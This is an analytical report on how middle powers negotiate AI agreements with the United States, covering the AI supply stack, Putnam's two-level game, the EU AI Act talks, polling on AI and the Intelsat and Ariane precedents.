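# Sovereignty, autarky and regulatory leverage in AI agreements between allies

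## What allied AI agreements are and what three political demands ask of them

An allied AI agreement is an arrangement between the United States and one or more friendly governments about access to advanced AI, the materials and machines it requires, or how cautiously companies develop it. Some are declarations that ministers sign, and others are commercial contracts with a government assurance attached. They exist because American companies build most of the frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and other countries want to use those models without depending entirely on the US government's goodwill.

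Voters and politicians in allied countries make three demands of AI agreements. They want their country to build its own AI, to control the AI that runs on its territory, and to keep its power to regulate foreign AI companies. Each demand is reasonable on its own, but a middle power will struggle to find an agreement that satisfies all three. Most American allies are middle powers, countries with economic or diplomatic weight that cannot match the United States or China in AI.

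### Who supplies what

Advanced AI depends on a stack of layers: energy, chips, data centres, models and applications. Chips and data centres together provide compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run AI models. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. A hospital or ministry that relies on a model every day needs inference every day, even if it never trains a model.

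Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a report from the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, went through the stack and listed who holds the strong positions. Simplified to five layers, their picture looks like this:

| Layer | The United States | Allies and partners |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Large supplier, but slow permits and crowded grids hold back expansion | Canada, the EU and the Nordic states are strong; Gulf states are emerging |
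| Chips | Leads in design | Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, South Korea makes memory, the Netherlands and Japan make the production equipment |
| Data centres and cloud | Home of the dominant cloud companies | The EU, Britain and Japan have weaker positions |
| Models | Leads at the frontier, with China | Britain, France, South Korea, India and the UAE are emerging |
| Applications | Leads in scale, with China | Britain, South Korea, India and the EU are active in particular sectors |

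The right-hand column is fuller than one might expect, but the middle of the stack is still very lopsided. Nvidia, an American company, accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Most of the chips then go to the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, puts the American share of AI compute since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries.

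A second estimate from Epoch AI groups compute by owner instead of location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The difference between the two measures matters for allies because a new data centre outside Frankfurt raises Germany's share by location, but if Microsoft owns the chips inside, it also raises an American company's share by ownership.

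Europe's cloud market shows how hard it is to grow out of this position. European cloud providers more than tripled their local revenues between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold. Their share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers' Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 70%. According to South Korean science ministry figures cited in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the United States had 59 notable AI models in 2025, China 35 and South Korea eight. Brookings adds that the Korean models are not on a par with the best.

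The dependence runs both ways, since American companies need Korean memory, Japanese materials and machines from the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet equipment that prints the most advanced chips. It is less clear whether this gives allies bargaining power. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop held by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once before its customers diversify away from it. Diversifying would presumably take much longer for lithography machines than for cheap electricity. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that the shortage of AI chips in 2026 has strengthened the American bargaining position.

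### Four kinds of agreement

In the simplest kind of agreement, the United States lets an ally's government or companies use frontier models, and the ally makes security or safety commitments in return. G7 leaders discussed a similar plan in June 2026. It would give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models to build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. An ally has to negotiate access with Washington as well as with the developers. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the Trump administration now dictates which companies get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

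In a supply-chain pact, each government offers what it has (minerals, factories, energy, investment) and promises to keep sensitive technology out of the wrong hands, in return for steadier supplies from the others. The largest is Pax Silica, a US-led declaration that started with seven countries in December 2025 and had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank. When the EU joined in June, the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) listed secure silicon supply and new openings for European business among the expected gains. In November, ten countries, including Japan, India, Britain and the UAE, signed a narrower pact, the San Francisco Declaration, against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*).

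Export and data-centre deals put American technology on foreign soil. The host country provides land, power and often capital, and gets advanced compute within its borders. Microsoft's 2024 partnership with G42, the UAE's state-aligned AI group, for example, separates ownership from control. As Tanner and colleagues describe it, the UAE owns the physical infrastructure through G42, while Microsoft runs the operation, provides the cloud services and carries compliance duties under an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". An American company therefore makes many of the governance and security decisions. Washington has since made such exports a policy through its American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages that combine hardware, data systems, models and cybersecurity.

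In agreements on safety or the pace of development, by contrast, a government or company offers information or restraint. Britain's AI Security Institute, for instance, tests American models before their release, so Britain gets an early look and the developers get expert testing. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials review new models first, "because they're American companies", as quoted in Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Little more than two weeks later, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the administration had dropped the request. The speed of both changes suggests that Britain's early look depends on American permission.

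Agreements on pace are further off. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help fill in the details, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, profit and President Trump's opposition as the obstacles. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) points out that restraint makes sense for one side only if it is confident enough that the other is constrained too. She is writing about rivals, but an ally that slowed its own companies while American ones carried on would have the same complaint.

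### The three demands and one imagined deal

Autarky means supplying oneself without foreign inputs. In AI, it is the demand that a country build and run its systems at home, ideally using chips it also makes there.

Sovereignty over deployment is a state's power to decide which AI systems run on its territory, on what terms, and who can switch them off. Who can switch them off became a practical concern in June 2026, when an American export-control order led Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all users.

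Regulatory leverage is the bargaining power a state gets from setting the terms on which foreign AI companies may sell in its market. It depends on having customers the companies would be very reluctant to lose, so the EU has a good deal of it and a small country has little.

A country can have one of these without the others. A ministry that downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the trained parameters) and runs it on its own servers controls the deployment without building the model. The EU regulates a lot of AI that European companies did not make. In the G42 deal, the UAE owns the infrastructure while Microsoft operates it.

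Now suppose that an ally agrees to host a large data centre in return for access to American frontier models. The agreement might have four main clauses:

1. The ally provides the land, the electricity and part of the money, and American companies provide the chips and the models.
2. An American company operates the site and must suspend service if Washington orders it to.
3. The ally gets access parity: any model on sale in the United States will be available to it on the same terms.
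4. The ally accepts American safety reviews and adds no approval process of its own.

Supporters of autarky will object to clause 1. They will ask why scarce electricity and public money should go to foreign technology, and will want domestic chips in the racks or a share of the capacity for domestic models. The ally's negotiators probably see clause 3 as the main benefit, but it does little to win over these critics because it guarantees supply of the product they want to replace.

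Someone who wants sovereignty over deployment may be happy with American chips and object only to clause 2. The remedies are a local operator, a copy of the model in local custody, or a notice period before any suspension. The US government has reasons to resist all three, because it cannot keep a model away from an adversary if it cannot switch the model off.

Clause 4 concerns regulatory leverage. An ally that signs it can no longer refuse a model, delay it or attach conditions, and so loses its best means of getting anything from American companies later. Governments have already signed softer language of this sort. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported in June that nearly three dozen countries had committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI.

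A concession on one clause gets a negotiator nothing on the others. A data centre run by a local company would still be full of Nvidia chips, and the US government could still turn off the models even if clause 4 were removed.

A government can sign only agreements that its parliament, its coalition partners and, eventually, its voters will accept. Political scientists call the set of such agreements the government's win-set. Each demand shrinks the win-set by an amount that depends on the issue's political salience, which is how much voters, parties and heads of government care about it.

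### What people mean by "AI sovereignty"

Politicians rarely separate the three demands and use "AI sovereignty" to refer to all of them. The autarkic meaning is common. *The new anatomy of AI and digital power* (2026), from Cambridge's Bennett School, describes the sovereign AI strategies of South Korea, Britain and the EU as generally favouring a full domestic stack, from data and hardware to deployed systems.

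Researchers tend to use "sovereignty" in a weaker sense. Tanner and colleagues define AI sovereignty as a range of strategies that increase a country's capacity to make independent decisions about AI, and they explicitly exclude literal autarky. The Stanford and Carnegie memo instead uses the term "AI agency", meaning a country's ability to carry out choices that serve its national interests. Under either definition, a country that buys American models but has a working fallback and can change suppliers counts as fairly sovereign, though a voter who takes the word to mean "made here" would disagree.

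These definitions are partly recommendations. Tanner and colleagues conclude that sovereignty over the full stack is infeasible for almost any country, and want governments to pursue "managed interdependence" through partnerships. They disclose that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC donate to Brookings, and state that no donation influenced the findings. The supply figures support their conclusion about feasibility, regardless of who funds Brookings. Their definition of sovereignty is more debatable, because it assumes that a country can be sovereign while American companies supply most of what it uses.

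Five positions on what a middle power should do come up again and again. Four of them are the strategies in Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper from the London institute of international affairs:

- Align with a superpower, as the UAE has with the United States, and accept exposure to its changes of mind in exchange for speed and privileged access.
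- Specialise in something that others cannot do without, as the Netherlands has through ASML.
- Share sovereignty, as EU members do when they pool research, computing and regulation to gain a weight that none of them has alone.
- Hedge, as Japan does by relying on Nvidia and American cloud companies while it pays for Japanese-language models for government use.

The remaining position is to build a rival frontier model, probably through a consortium of countries patterned on Airbus, the European aircraft maker. This comes closest to what autarky demands, though even a consortium would have to buy most of its chips from abroad. Chatham House calls interest in such projects aspirational but growing, and says the EU will not become a frontier AI leader. A broader version is a "third stack" built on open-source models and varied hardware. According to the Stanford and Carnegie memo, enough countries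 are unlikely to coordinate their buying to sustain it, and Washington might treat the attempt as a challenge to its national security and offer the members separate deals to break it up.

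## How public attention narrows what governments can sign

Governments take months or years to negotiate an agreement, and public interest in AI can change a lot in that time. Anton Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* (March 2025) argues that this mismatch in speed is a large part of why governments will struggle to agree on AI rules before a crisis forces them to.

Suppose officials from several countries negotiate about AI as a matter of consumer protection. They make concessions on that basis, and after a year they have a draft. Then a new product gets voters interested in AI, and politicians begin to see it as a question of economic policy, jobs or national security. A concession that made sense as consumer protection may look foolish as industrial policy, so the officials have to defend their draft on grounds they never considered.

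Meanwhile, AI has started to matter in elections, and decisions are moving up from ministry advisers to ministers and heads of government. In Leicht's account, these leaders have little reason to trust the draft agreement, because the people who wrote it had other priorities and may have missed what now seems most important.

Picking better negotiators at the start won't solve this, because nobody knows which AI issue will draw public attention first. A team of national security officials would have the wrong expertise if voters turn out to care about jobs. A government may also recognize AI's importance several times as the technology improves, and revise its priorities each time. Leicht concludes that governments should prepare narrow agreements that they can sign quickly after a crisis.

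### The late fight over the EU AI Act

Leicht's main example is the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. He describes it as a technocratic bill that almost failed once AI became a mainstream issue. The record of the negotiations supports most of this, although the law did pass.

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, but the proposal did not precisely address foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots, according to the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during negotiations over the law. Soon afterwards the Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed extending some of the rules for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels.

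The crisis came a year later, in the final talks between the Council and the European Parliament. France and Germany asked for the planned approach to foundation models to be dropped, arguing that it would hurt European companies such as the French developer Mistral. Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended the meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that when he left the room he would have put the law's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%", though he was back to even odds a few days later.

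Italy then joined France and Germany in a paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct, as Agence Europe reported. They wanted the law to cover the uses of AI instead of the foundation models. This was industrial policy, and the industry had good access to the people making it. Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral who had been President Macron's digital economy minister until the year before, led the company's lobbying, according to Fortune (2023).

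In December 2023, after more than 37 hours of talks, the negotiators reached a deal. According to Agence Europe, Parliament's approach to foundation models seemed to have prevailed. Developers of models that pose "systemic risks", which the deal defined by the amount of computation used in training, would have to evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. The codes of conduct remained as a supplement to these duties. Within days, Macron complained that the EU might end up regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent" (Brussels Signal, 2023).

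French officials spent January looking for enough allies to change the text or reject it. Bertuzzi (2024), reporting for Euractiv, explained why they failed:

- Belgium, which chaired the Council, offered governments a choice between the existing text and nothing.
- Germany's digital minister opposed the law, but his coalition partners did not, and he gave way.
- Italy had no leading AI start-up to protect and did not want a row while it chaired the G7.
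- France's economy ministry disliked the deal, but its culture ministry wanted protection for copyright holders and its interior ministry was happy with the exceptions for police.

On 2 February 2024 all 27 governments' ambassadors approved the law.

Leicht is therefore right that AI moved to a different policy area, at least in Paris and Berlin, but it is less clear that this happened in the European Parliament. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied how parliamentary documents described AI between 2020 and 2024. According to a summary in CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they found that the narratives, which already included global competition in AI, stayed largely the same even after ChatGPT's release. The evidence for distrust is also thin, because France objected to what the rules would do to Mistral and would have done so whoever had drafted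 them.

The ending also fits poorly with Leicht's argument, but the same may not happen in agreements between allies. The Council could pass the law by a qualified majority, so France needed other governments' help to block it, whereas a government negotiating directly with Washington can refuse on its own.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2026, when a head of government again intervened late and the deal again survived in some form. Bracy reports in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* that Parliament and Council met on 28 April to agree on changes to the AI Act and gave up after 12 hours because they disagreed about its overlap with industry-specific rules. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had made a last-ditch push to cut the rules for industrial AI. The EU AI Act Newsletter relayed a Euractiv report that his coalition partners, the Social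 Democrats, had written to their European colleagues the day before the talks to urge them to resist. According to the Council of the EU, the two institutions later settled on a mechanism that limits the AI Act where an industry's own law has similar requirements.

### Putnam's two-level game

Leicht explains why a draft loses support at home. The political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) gave the standard account of how losing support at home affects bargaining abroad, based partly on an economic deal that Western leaders struck in Bonn in 1978.

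Putnam pictures each leader as playing at two tables at once, one with foreign leaders and the other with domestic parties, ministries, interest groups and legislators. A move that makes sense at one table, such as raising energy prices, may be disastrous at the other. Any deal the leaders reach must then be ratified at home. Putnam uses "ratification" for any domestic decision needed to endorse a deal or carry it out, including formal votes such as the two-thirds majority the US Senate needs for a treaty. In this sense, ratification fails if a government promises its creditors an austerity programme and the unions refuse to cooperate.

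Putnam's win-set is the set of agreements that would win the necessary majority at home in a yes-or-no vote. The vote has to be yes or no because both sides must ratify the same text, and an amendment by one reopens the talks with the other. Constituents therefore have to choose between the agreement and no agreement, even if they would have preferred different terms. Belgium gave France the same choice in January 2024.

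A win-set therefore shrinks when the people whose support a government needs at home think they can manage without a deal. Public attention changes who those people are. Putnam argues that politicisation often activates groups who worry less about failing to reach an agreement, and cites the Panama Canal negotiations of the 1970s, where it reduced flexibility on both sides. The same could easily happen with AI. While an access deal is obscure, the people following it are likely to be the companies and ministries that would lose the models if it failed. Once it is on the news, voters who have never knowingly used those models for anything important also become involved.

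A small win-set can cause an agreement to fail even after leaders have reached it. Putnam distinguishes governments that choose to break their word from those that cannot keep it because ratification fails, and he calls the second case involuntary defection. For example, during the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule known as the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to go along. Partners who expect involuntary defection will offer less when they negotiate.

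### An example with numbers

Suppose the United States and an ally are negotiating over access to frontier models, and every possible agreement is scored for strictness from 0, where the ally gets the models without conditions, to 100, where Washington controls every use. Congress will accept nothing below 40, because it worries about models leaking to adversaries. The ally's parliament will accept anything up to 60. Any agreement between 40 and 60 can therefore pass on both sides.

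Now the subject becomes prominent in the ally's politics, and the most its parliament will accept falls from 60 to 35. The United States still needs at least 40, so no agreement can pass, even though the two governments may want one as much as before.

A side payment is a benefit that one negotiator adds to a deal to win over people who would otherwise reject it. Here, an American side payment must raise the ally's limit from 35 to at least 40 to make any agreement possible. An increase of exactly 5 points would leave only one agreement that both sides can ratify, and restoring the original range of agreements would take 25 points. The ally could also lower the American minimum by offering Congress something, such as tighter security at its data centres. If the minimum fell to 38, the American side payment would need to raise the ally's limit by only 3 points.

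The size of the side payment needed to save a deal depends on who receives it. Suppose the ally's parliament has 100 members and a deal needs 51 votes. Before the subject drew public attention, 51 members would accept a strictness of up to 60 and the other 49 opposed any deal. Public attention then frightens 12 of the 51, who will now accept no more than 35. An agreement at 40 has 39 votes and needs all 12 of the frightened members. A small research institute that satisfies those 12 would save the deal, while a vast data centre in a region whose members already support it would add no votes. Putnam makes the general point that a side payment matters for how much it raises the chance of ratification, regardless of its value to the country as a whole.

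He also points out that a small win-set can be an advantage. A negotiator who can honestly say "I could never get that through parliament" is harder to push around. During the Panama Canal talks, President Carter warned Panama's leader in a letter that further American concessions would threaten the treaty in the Senate. If the two sides in the example always split the difference, the results look like this:

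| Most the ally's parliament will accept | Agreements both sides can ratify | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 to 60 | 50 |
| 45 | 40 to 45 | 42.5 |
| 35 | None | No deal |

An ally that wants looser conditions does best in the middle row. It has an incentive to let its voters get angry, or to exaggerate their anger, and to stop just before the overlap disappears. That point is hard to judge, and Putnam reports that the negotiators in 1978 were usually wrong about one another's domestic politics. He also warns that rallying the public behind a tough position can change attitudes irreversibly. A minister who spends a year denouncing American control over the country's hospitals may struggle to sign a compromise that leaves some of it in place.

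Putnam's model also gives a reason to doubt Leicht's pessimism about heads of government. Leaders usually have more side payments to offer than officials do, and more goodwill at home, so foreign governments prefer to negotiate with them. A prime minister who receives an AI agreement may throw out the officials' work, as Leicht expects, or may be the only person able to win over the 12 members with side payments. A popular leader can presumably win them over more easily.

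### When the objection is about identity

A side payment works on people who want something a negotiator can supply. Hooghe and Marks (2009), in *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration*, give a reason to expect that some opponents will want something else. They argue that European integration once rested on a "permissive consensus", in which the public left the subject to its leaders. Elections and referendums then politicised it, and the consensus gave way to a "constraining dissensus", in which the preferences of voters and national parties determine how much power countries will share. Hooghe and Marks consider identity critical to this conflict.

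The demand that AI be built at home is partly like this. A voter who objects to the price of American models may accept a discount, but it is not obvious what to offer someone who thinks a self-respecting country shouldn't run its schools on foreign software. That voter's limit on the scale above may be close to zero at any price.

Hodson and Puetter (2019) observe that European integration has intensified since the Maastricht Treaty, which created the EU, and that this fits badly with the theory that public dissensus constrains it. They argue that mainstream governing parties circumvented the dissensus. If so, a hostile public may affect the form of an agreement more than whether one exists. Governments that fear a parliamentary fight can choose a declaration or a commercial contract over a treaty. These are easier to sign, but also easier for a later government to drop.

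### How much voters care

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults conducted between 24 and 28 September 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In February, 63% of Americans told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). The two polls are not quite comparable, since 16% of Pew's respondents were "not sure" and AP-NORC's figures leave almost no room for such an answer. Still, they give little sign that this worry grew between February and September.

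Other worries about AI did grow. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs. Of the 1,397 adults surveyed, 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% the year before, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*.

Fear of AI does not necessarily decide how people vote. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presented a survey of 3,008 registered American voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June for the magazine The Argument. In the survey, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, and 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, only about 2% both expected extinction and ranked AI that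 high. Most of the 6% must therefore have chosen AI for other reasons.

The wording of the questions explains part of the difference. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, Associated Press, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in AP-NORC's poll called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. But respondents could call everything important, and nearly as many gave protecting workers the same rating, while about half gave it to promoting innovation. Jain's survey let respondents choose only two issues, so AI had to compete with prices, health care and everything else, much as it does in a general election.

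The 6% may be out of date. The survey came before the American order that suspended Anthropic's models in June, and before the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace in September. Ortutay and Sanders report that by October, data centres were prominent in major midterm races. A small national share can also hide a lot of local anger. Putnam expects the people most affected by an agreement to have special influence over its ratification, and a town fighting a data centre fits that description.

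It is unclear which party would gain if AI became a voting issue. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI, and 67% disapproved. Putnam says America's negotiating partners have reason to worry whenever its president is weak at home. An ally that accepts Trump's promises on model access has to wonder whether Congress, or the next president, will honour them.

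All these respondents are Americans, and most of the questions are about the pace of AI or its effects on them. Their answers are evidence about the American minimum, which was 40 in the example. The ally's maximum depends on how Germans, Canadians or Koreans feel about dependence on the United States. It would be useful to ask them whether they would still refuse the deal if the alternative meant, for example, higher taxes or a less capable model in the local hospital. Asking only whether they worry about dependence would tell us little, for the same reason that the American extinction figure does.

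### Attention that helps

Public attention can also create demand for an agreement. The popularity of chatbots put rules for foundation models on the AI Act's agenda. The same public interest that brought Macron into the argument had given the Parliament a reason to fight for those rules. Similarly, Leicht notes that the naval arms race after the First World War continued until British and American political incentives shifted, and that governments signed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 only after that.

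In the worked example, the effect of a demand for safety depends on whose voters make it. If the ally's public becomes frightened of dangerous models, its parliament may accept stricter conditions, and its limit might rise from 60 to 70, which widens the range of possible agreements. If the American public has the same fear, Congress may insist on at least 50 instead of 40, which narrows the range. A scare in both countries raises both numbers by 10, so the possible agreements become stricter but the range stays the same width. Inside the EU, the range seems to have narrowed from both ends, as ChatGPT raised the minimum strictness the Parliament would accept and Mistral's success lowered the maximum France would accept. The talks nearly collapsed because both happened in the same year.

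Too little attention can prevent deals as well. In a later essay, *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht complained that leaders of middle powers did not understand how much they would need American chips and models. He pointed to the Biden administration's diffusion framework, which sorted countries into three tiers with different limits on importing advanced chips. India was in the middle tier and the EU's members were split between tiers, yet he found no meaningful public reaction and little high-level bargaining. The UAE did bargain, and obtained an export deal that the framework would not have allowed. In Putnam's terms, most of these governments underrated the cost of no agreement, so they were unwilling to give up much to get one.

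This contradicts Leicht's earlier essay less than it seems to. Attention to what a country would lose without a deal should widen its win-set, and attention to what it would give up by signing should narrow it. Leaders who follow AI closely are more likely to think about losing access. Voters who hear about it through a foreign-owned data centre or a model that an American official switched off will probably think about who controls the technology.

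A survey experiment could test whether public attention narrows what governments can sign. Researchers in an allied country would show one group a news story about a dangerous AI model, a second group a story about American control over AI, and a third group no story. They would then describe the same versions of an access agreement to all three groups, some stricter than others, and ask whether respondents preferred each version to no agreement. If attention itself narrows the range of agreements the public will accept, both stories should lower acceptance. If the subject of the attention matters more, the story about a dangerous model should raise acceptance of strict safety conditions, and the story about American control should lower it.

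Negotiating drafts would be better evidence, because they record what governments were willing to sign. Researchers could compare drafts from before and after a jump in news coverage to see whether governments withdrew clauses they had already accepted or agreed to ones they had refused. But coverage usually jumps when a new model appears or something goes wrong, so a government that changes its position the following month may be responding to its voters, or it may have learned what the model can do.

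## Two earlier cases: Intelsat and the transatlantic trade talks

Earlier negotiations between allies can provide some of this evidence. In 1964 the United States and its allies agreed to share a single satellite network, Intelsat, and they argued for most of the next nine years about who should control it. In 2013 the United States and the EU opened talks on a trade agreement, and more than three million people signed a petition against it. Few voters followed the satellite negotiations, so Intelsat mainly shows how allies pursue industrial interests and control when the public isn't watching. The trade talks show how public attention can affect a negotiation.

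### Intelsat's interim agreements

President Kennedy announced plans for a global satellite system in May 1961, a month after the Soviet Union put the first man in space. The United States was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes two further motives: Washington wanted influence in developing countries, and it wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private network that served only rich ones. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, Comsat, to build the system with other countries. Telephone and telegraph companies held half its shares and the public held the other half, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors.

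European governments thought about threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology, so they negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gave each member a quota that fixed its share of the costs, ownership and votes. Comsat had 61%, the European members had 30.5% between them, and Canada, Australia and Japan had the remaining 8.5%. Comsat was also the manager, so it ran the satellites, chose most of the contractors and signed the contracts in its own name.

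Routine decisions needed a majority of the votes, which Comsat had on its own. Important decisions, such as those on budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, needed 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, or 73.5 at the start. The other members had only 39 votes, so Comsat could veto any of these decisions. But to pass one, it needed 12.5 votes from its partners. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so some Europeans had to agree. If the members had not settled certain decisions about the first satellites within 60 days, the extra votes required fell to 8.5, and Comsat could then pass them without the Europeans.

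New members reduced everyone's quota, but the founders limited newcomers to a combined 17%. Comsat's share therefore could not fall below 83% of its initial 61%, or about 50.6%.

The contract rules were just as favourable to American industry. Comsat had to look for the best equipment at the best price, and would spread contracts among the members' countries only when bids were comparable in quality, price and timing. Since American companies had a long lead, comparable bids were presumably rare. Members could use inventions from Intelsat contracts royalty-free in the shared system, except inventions for rockets.

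In return for these terms, the United States promised to renegotiate them. The agreement required a conference on permanent arrangements, which the members hoped would take effect by January 1970. According to Forethought, the American negotiators expected their lead to shrink and wanted the interim terms to last as long as possible.

### What the allies got in 1973

By the late 1960s the Europeans had good reason to complain. Comsat preferred to do research itself, and outside contracts made up only 13% of its spending in 1968. Under pressure from other members, Comsat raised this share to 50% by 1972, but Intelsat still spent 92% of its money in the United States, which had provided 52% of the capital.

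American officials knew that the terms would have to change. *INTELSAT Conference Issues* (Doyle, Miller and colleagues, 1968), a set of internal position papers, reported a European demand that no country, and no group of the two or three largest, should be able to block or impose a decision. The papers concluded that a permanent American veto was "not obtainable" and discussed what to ask for in exchange, such as a guarantee that Comsat would remain manager for some years. The officials also looked for the least damaging way to give up the veto. They thought a rule that no two members could block a decision would do little harm, because the United States could almost always find two others to vote with it.

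The officials also wanted an agreement that would not count as a treaty under American law. A Comsat paper in the same collection warned that a treaty would cause delay and controversy in the Senate. Even on an issue this obscure, the negotiators were trying to limit how many people at home had to approve the agreement.

The permanent agreement took force on 12 February 1973, as the UN Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* records, three years later than planned. The Europeans did well on votes and management, and less well on the demands that mattered most to their industry:

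| Demand | Interim terms, 1964 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Comsat has 61% and a veto | American share cannot exceed 40%, and the veto goes |
| Management | Comsat | Intelsat takes over, with a transition until 1979 |
| Contracts | Best bid wins | More outside contracts, but most of the money stays in the United States |
| Regional satellites | One global system only | Members may build them after an Intelsat review |
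| Rockets | No shared technology | No reliable promise of launches, and Europe builds Ariane |

### Symphonie and the Ariane rocket

Permission to build a regional satellite is of little use without a rocket to launch the satellite. From 1965, American policy was to give no help that would significantly encourage other countries to develop communications satellites. France and West Germany were nevertheless developing two experimental communications satellites, called Symphonie, partly to improve their bargaining position in the Intelsat talks.

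In 1968 they asked NASA for launches. NASA was willing to provide them for a fee if the two sides could agree that the satellites were experimental. Symphonie's directors took this to mean that the United States would refuse to launch a commercial version.

The United States made a broader offer in 1970. If Europe paid for a substantial part of the American space programme after Apollo, including at least 10% of the cost of developing the Space Shuttle, it could buy launches for any peaceful purpose consistent with international agreements. The State Department's U. Alexis Johnson told the Europeans in October that the offer would cover a regional satellite unless Intelsat's assembly found against it. After Comsat objected, Johnson reassured the company's president in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs* (1971) that the United States would now treat a satellite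 as rejected unless two-thirds of the assembly voted in favour.

This meant that Europe had to win a two-thirds majority, where before it had only to prevent one against it. If all 77 Intelsat members voted, Europe would need 52 on its side, up from 26 under the October terms. Johnson saw "only the remotest possibility" that Europe could reach two-thirds against American opposition. The United States was about to lose its veto inside Intelsat, but it would keep something very close to a veto over European launches.

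Later in 1971 Washington stopped making launches conditional on European money for the Shuttle, but it kept the two-thirds rule. It also said it would oppose a European system that carried anything more than television to North Africa and the eastern Mediterranean.

Meanwhile, Europe's own rocket, Europa II, failed on its launch in November 1971, and the Europeans cancelled it in April 1973. In July they agreed on a package that included a new French-designed rocket, later called Ariane. The Symphonie satellites still needed a launcher, so France and West Germany accepted the American conditions in June 1974. The satellites were launched from Florida in December 1974 and August 1975, and could serve only experimental and humanitarian purposes, according to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*.

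Europeans still use this story as an argument for autonomy. In the Space.com article *ESA chief calls for greater European space autonomy*, the analyst Marco Aliberti describes Ariane as a response to the American refusal to launch Symphonie for commercial use, which left European governments feeling they had no choice. André Lebeau, a former head of the French space agency, thought France could never have won approval for Ariane if the United States had sold the two launches without conditions.

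Europe chose Ariane eleven months before France and West Germany accepted the final American conditions for Symphonie, so the reason for that choice must have been the years of uncertain offers that came before. European governments also did not all agree that they had to build their own rocket. Britain thought American rockets were cheaper and good enough, and West Germany withdrew its support for a European rocket after Europa II failed. The American conditions gave French supporters of a rocket a strong argument, but France still needed concessions to win over the other two governments. West Germany got Spacelab, a laboratory to fly on the American Shuttle, and Britain got a maritime communications satellite.

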